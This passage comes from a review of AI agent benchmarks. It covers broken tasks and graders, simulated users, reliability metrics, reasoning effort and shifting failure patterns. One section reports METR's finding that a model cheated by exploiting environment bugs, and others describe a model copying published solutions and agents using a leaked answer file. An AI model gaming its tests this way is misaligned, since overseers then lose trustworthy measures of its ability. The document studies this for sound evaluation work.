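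If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no agent could score above about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, but the model knew about it from training, and its reasoning referred to the later software release that introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some original fixes, although it doesn't report how often this worked. A score could therefore rise because a newer model had seen more of the answers, even if it was no better at fixing code.

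OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public set has 731 longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks the filter had passed. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, so most of the broken tasks had other faults, such as over-strict tests and misleading instructions.

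Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Sorted by direction, their changes were:

| Effect of the fault | Fault | Tasks repaired or discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Can fail correct work | Fault in the grader or environment | 247 |
| | Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 |
| | Instructions contradict the tests | 15 |
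| Makes the task too easy | Insufficient tests | 34 |
| | Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 |
| Other | Miscellaneous | 21 |

For 223 of the 480 tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, often to run fewer irrelevant tests, so the total doesn't mean that two thirds of the old grades were wrong. Some repairs did affect results greatly. In one task, the instructions led agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app", but the tests expected "Sample", and every attempt failed. After the team added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems in the comparison succeeded. Every system had failed 18 such tasks before the team repaired the instructions, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them.

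On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the lowest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. Scores on the repaired set may overstate the best models' ability. The team found some of the faults by examining failed runs of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to repair tasks whose faults had lowered those models' scores. The models may also have memorized the original fixes. Even so, a second engineer confirmed each revised instruction by solving the task without seeing the reference solution, which is good evidence that the repairs were sound.

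Some of the old scores had also been too high. During an earlier round of repairs, one frontier model turned out to have copied the published solution in 351 tasks it had solved. Without access to those solutions, it solved only 237 of the 351. Albayaydh and colleagues warn against confusing real progress with corrections of earlier measurement errors. When some repairs to a benchmark raise scores and others lower them, a jump from 80% to 99% can reflect both progress and corrections.

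### Broken environments and simulated users

Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, about a third of the total, needed repair. Some had more than one fault. In 57% of the 28, the instructions didn't match the tests. In 43%, the task relied on something outside the benchmark, such as a website or a software version, that had since changed. In 29%, the limits on time, memory or processing power were too tight. The repaired version gives the reference solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needs wherever a limit had been too tight.

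The harness and the grader can also be incompatible. In 13 of Dan and colleagues' runs, the agent rebuilt part of a program with one version of a tool, and the grader crashed because it used a different version. The benchmark recorded all 13 runs as failures.

A language model playing the customer can also cause failures. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the simulated caller sometimes repeats a request that the agent has already carried out. If the agent acts on it again, the final records are wrong. In the flight example, this could produce a duplicate booking that looked like the agent's fault. EVA-Bench uses an LLM judge to check for such caller errors so that they don't count against the agent.

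Estimates of how often the simulated user's errors affect the result vary widely. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), people checked 194 conversations and found four (about 2%) in which the simulated user's error could have prevented success. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, reports errors that affected the result in 23.9% of conversations for one pairing of agent and simulated user. *J-tau* used an LLM judge to count these errors, and the models and language also differed, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for other benchmarks.

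Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with real people. The agent ran on GPT-4o throughout and handled retail tasks from τ-bench. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's score from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Conversations with simulated users | Conversations with real people |
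|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 22 | 11 |
| Only the user | 18 | 28 |
| Agent and user together | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |

About half of the failures with simulated users were not the agent's fault. The agent also made different kinds of mistakes with simulated users than with people. It gave wrong or incomplete information in 31.4% of tasks with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% for the various groups of people. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of tasks with simulated users and 7.6% to 13.3% with people. A developer who relied on simulated conversations would therefore focus too much on the agent's replies and too little on its unnecessary actions. The developer would also miss differences between customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

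Errors by real people aren't benchmark faults in the same way, because a company's customers will make them too. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded in 61% of τ²-bench conversations with people. The user or the environment caused nearly half of the failures, and excluding those raised the success rate to 75%. The 75% is the better measure of the agent's own skill, but the 61% is more relevant to a company that wants to know how many customers will get what they need.

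### Runs in which the agent cheated

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It normally counts such runs as failures. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

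| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How a benchmark counts cheating can change a model's success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three are honest successes, three are honest failures and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if they are left out and 70% if they count as successes.

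Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing ones. (OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve METR's post, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

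A count of failure modes should list cheating separately from runs in which the model couldn't do the work. METR believes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't describe the model alone. Results from a harness that leaks data don't describe the model alone either. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all their results from one τ-bench harness after they inspected the logs and found leaked data.

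### Separating the agent's faults from the benchmark's

Checking each recorded failure before labelling it is one way to keep benchmark faults out of a failure count. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) does this for 150 runs. Labellers first decide whether the agent, the grader or a broken task caused the failure, and they assign a failure mode only if the agent did. This is hard to automate. Two language models from different companies gave different verdicts or categories in 74 of the 150 runs, and people had to settle those cases.

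Several such checks have found many more false failures than false passes. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two human annotators re-graded runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified. They found no false passes, but counted 37 and 35 false failures. Some tasks had several valid solutions but the grading script accepted only one, so it could, for example, reject an agent that had used typed commands instead of the mouse. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the graders for one set of coding tasks. Of these faults, 24 caused correct work to fail and two allowed incorrect work to pass.

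This pattern may partly arise because developers have much more reason to investigate a good agent's failure than to question a pass. When researchers closely examined successful runs on τ-bench, they found many in which the agent had broken the airline's or shop's rules.

Benchmark writers can also have a motive to make grading strict, since a low pass rate makes their tasks look difficult. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, lists this among the main sources of faulty grading. Its contributors explained why GPT-6 Astra had failed their tasks, and reviewers who checked about 60 of these explanations against the traces found correct results that the grader had rejected. The experts' own materials scored 96.2% on average when graded, which is a more realistic maximum than 100% for comparing agents.

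## Whether better models remove these failures

When scores rise on a sound benchmark, agents are failing less often overall, but the scores don't show which failures have become rarer. To find out, researchers would have to run older and newer models on the same tasks, with the same harness and level of reasoning effort, and label all the traces by the same method. Otherwise, the count of each failure can change for reasons other than the model. For example, a new harness might block malformed calls, and a new judge might label the same trace differently.

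A benchmark score limits how often a fault can occur if that fault always makes a run fail. If an agent passes 95% of its runs and the grading is correct, at most 5% of the runs contain such a fault. The limit doesn't apply to faults that can occur in a passing run, such as changing a booking without consent.

Almost no published data meet all the conditions. These are the closest comparisons for each kind of failure:

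| Kind of failure | Closest comparison | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or malformed tool calls | GPT-4 completed 73% of ToolScan's requests, and Qwen3-32B makes 96% of the Berkeley leaderboard's single calls correctly | The tests differ |
| Guessed values | GPT-5.4 wrongly acts or waits about one time in five | No older models faced the same cases |
| Broken constraints | Without help, GPT-4-Turbo's TravelPlanner plans were valid 4.4% of the time and o1-preview's 10.0% | Different task sets, and both models date from 2024 |
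| Loops | METR found that newer models repeat failed actions less | The finding dates from early 2025 |
| False success | Rates ranged from 13% to 79% of failed runs on the same τ²-bench tasks | It compares different models, not generations |
| Coordination faults | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about half of their solo success rate in pairs, and weaker models lost less | It compares stronger and weaker models, not generations |
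| Broken policies | *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found fewer violations in recent models | It covers only 26 customer service tasks |

### Where agents have clearly improved

Albayaydh and colleagues identify substantial progress in choosing a tool in a single turn and in completing short web tasks and narrowly defined coding tasks. On curated requests, even an open model like Qwen3-32B now has little room to improve at single-turn tool choice.

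On WebArena, the best success rate rose from about 14% when the benchmark appeared to 61.7% roughly eighteen months later, while people succeed about 78% of the time. Faults in WebArena's grading raised scores by at most about five points, so they can't explain the gain. But the 61.7% came from a specialised harness for business use, so some of the improvement may be due to the harness rather than the model.

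Albayaydh and colleagues report that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from about 20% in mid-2024 to above 50–60% by 2026, but the second figure is too low, since the best score had reached 80.9% by early 2026. OpenAI then found that the benchmark contained faulty tests and that models had memorised fixes, so the rise exaggerates the improvement. However, all 11 systems tested on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro solved at least 87.2% of the tasks, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. Memorisation may have raised these scores too, but agents now seldom fail a coding task whose instructions match its tests.

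The synthesis also understates progress on long tasks. It cites METR's 2025 finding that the best models succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. METR has since estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours. The synthesis gives a doubling time of seven months for the length of tasks agents can complete, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. (A correction in March lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.) An agent must avoid or repair most serious errors to finish such long tasks, but METR's estimates don't show which errors became rarer.

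### Measuring reliability across two years of models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* comes closest to a fair comparison across model generations. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. On each benchmark, they ran every model in the same harness.

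The study has twelve measures, grouped under four qualities:

| Quality | What it covers | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, similar steps and similar costs | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives changed conditions | Reworded the requests, made tools fail and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
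| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Had GPT-4o review the traces |

To measure the consistency of results, the team take the share *p* of a task's runs that succeed and compute

(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent passes all five runs or fails all five. Four passes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

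Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that agents' overall reliability improved only slightly over two years while their accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker doesn't yet cover GPT-6 Astra or other later models.

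Recent models broke fewer rules and their confidence was better calibrated, but they improved little at discrimination, which is giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right than to the ones they got wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a user decide which results to check.

These are five agents from the tracker's leaderboard, chosen to cover the range of accuracy:

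| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination (0.5 = guessing) | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1% |
| 66.5% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 4% |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 9% |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 16% |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 33% |

Across all 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92, so more accurate agents are nearly always more reliable. The claim that reliability lags behind is based on it rising less than accuracy, but the two scales aren't really comparable. The least accurate agent already scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because failing the same tasks every time counts as consistent. It also scores 0.92 for robustness, so better models have little room to improve on that score.

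Trends in outcome consistency are also hard to interpret, because the measure is lowest when an agent succeeds about half the time. When a model improves from never solving a task to solving it in three runs out of five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, although any user would prefer the new model. Agents may therefore have become steadier on tasks they can do, even though measured consistency stayed flat over two years.

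The discrimination results are better evidence that some weaknesses persist. The leaderboard's most accurate agent is tied for the lowest discrimination score, barely above guessing. It fails a fifth of its tasks, and its confidence gives almost no indication of which ones.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures reliability only near perfect accuracy, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The leaderboard supports this, since three agents with accuracies between 79.0% and 80.0% broke a rule in 6%, 3% and 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, for example in an agent that suggests ideas.

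Four readers of the study pointed out that its original formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in three ways, including through a file that held the correct answer beside the question. The overall trend remained after the team fixed both problems and added newer models.

*New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study with 14 models, called the findings tentative. They still seem so, since another harness might produce a different pattern and each of the 26 airline tasks counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the same four qualities, warns that agent rankings can change with the task sample and the judge. It also proposes measuring recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside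 systems or keep a memory.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many models let a developer choose how much they reason before acting. If extra reasoning removed failures, a developer could reduce them without waiting for a better model. The two largest comparisons seem to disagree about whether it does:

| | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and o4-mini | Twelve newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
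| Effort compared | None and high for Claude, low and high for o4-mini | The lowest and highest of three levels |
| Tasks | Nine benchmarks in coding, web use, science and customer service | 100 everyday tasks, mostly involving files |
| Comparisons in which more effort raised the score | 15 of 36 | 50 of 59 |

Each comparison in the last row holds the model, harness and benchmark constant. The usual summary of ShellBench is that eleven of twelve models improved. That averages over harnesses, so the 50 of 59 figure is closer to how Kapoor and colleagues counted.

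Their abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Albayaydh and colleagues repeat the claim. But accuracy rose in 15 of the 36 comparisons, and the other 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, 15 or fewer gains would occur by chance about one time in five. The result is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm, though it shows that these models didn't reliably benefit from it.

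In ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 benefited most from extra effort. Its score rose by 19.1 percentage points, from 29.8% at the lowest effort level to 48.9% at the highest. The three leading models gained between 2.9 and 4.2 points, and Muse Wonder Full gained 0.4. Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1 points, mostly because its score in one harness, Pi, fell from 61.3% to 46.0%. In the other four harnesses, it lost an average of 1.3 points. Pi is also one of the two harnesses in which Gemini often left no files. Those runs may explain some of the loss, but Koc and colleagues don't break them down by effort.

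Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The older Claude models had a budget of only 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and newer models may use their time better. ShellBench's tasks also require the agent to compare conflicting files and meet every criterion, so checking the work again probably helps. Its estimates are also steadier because each model's score at each level covers at least 1,200 runs. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

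How an agent uses the extra effort may also matter. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their results with tools, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Stronger agents may check more often, so the checks may not have caused the success.

Effort also complicates comparisons between models. Muse Wonder 1.0 beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ShellBench by 37.8% to 29.8% at the lowest effort level, but lost by 42.7% to 48.9% at the highest. If a study tested an old model at one level and its successor at another, a change of setting could look like progress.

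A developer can also use extra computation to make several attempts at the same task. Albayaydh and colleagues report that General AgentBench, a 2026 study of ten leading agents, found no reliable benefit from either longer runs or more attempts. The study attributes the result for longer runs to a "context ceiling", the point at which the agent has too much material to keep track of and additional reasoning stops helping. This fits DeepSeek-V3.2's results on LOCA-bench, where much longer runs brought almost no extra successes.

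A "verification gap" limits the benefit of repeated attempts: an agent may produce a correct answer but be unable to tell which of its attempts was correct. On ShellBench, agents passed 44.4% of single attempts on average, and at least one of three attempts passed in 61.2% of cases. A perfect judge of the three attempts would therefore add almost 17 percentage points, while picking one at random would add nothing.

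GPT-6 Astra passed some attempts and failed others in about 26% of its ShellBench cases. Picking an attempt at random in those cases finds a passing one 52% of the time and leaves the score at 62.5%. A method that picked correctly 80% of the time would raise the score to about 70%. The Princeton study suggests that an agent's own confidence may not be good enough for picking attempts, because it distinguished poorly between successes and failures. However, that study compared different tasks rather than several attempts at the same task.

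### How the mix of failures can change

As models improve, some failures may disappear faster than others. Suppose an older and a newer agent each handle 100 flight changes:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 92 |
| Failed with an obvious error | 30 | 2 |
| Failed but looked correct | 10 | 6 |
| Share of failures that looked correct | 25% | 75% |

Failures that look correct become rarer with the newer agent, but their share of all failures rises from a quarter to three quarters. The share of any kind of failure rises whenever that kind falls by a smaller proportion than the total. The chance that a correct-looking booking is wrong also falls, from 10 in 70 (14%) to 6 in 98 (6%).

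Better models might deal with obvious faults before subtle ones, since Kraishan found that agents notice error messages much more often than wrong values. In *WorldBench*, the smallest models mostly ran out of steps, which is easy to detect, while the stronger ones mostly produced a wrong output. The number of faults can change too. In ITBench, the strongest model's failed runs contained the fewest failure modes.

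The evidence across generations is more limited and less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that total violations fell in recent models, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations for every model. Tool failures such as timeouts reduced accuracy very little for most models. This isn't new, though, because the least accurate agent on Princeton University's leaderboard handled them as well as the best.

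The remaining violations also weren't clearly milder. The study scores severity from 0 to 1, where 1 means the violations do no harm. The four most accurate agents scored 0.88, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.47, while the three least accurate scored 0.73, 0.45 and 0.40. The best agents broke rules in so few tasks that one serious incident could change their scores a lot.

ShellBench offers a further check, but it only compares strong and weak models from the same period. Some runs failed only because the model didn't name its sources or used outdated information. Many of these would look acceptable to a user who didn't check the files. Runs with only these faults made up 11% to 12% of all runs by the three leading models and 20% to 24% of those by the three weakest. They accounted for 29% to 33% of the leading models' failures and 24% to 35% of the weakest models' failures. The stronger models therefore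 had fewer of these subtle failures, roughly in proportion to their fewer failures overall, and the expected shift towards subtle failures didn't appear.
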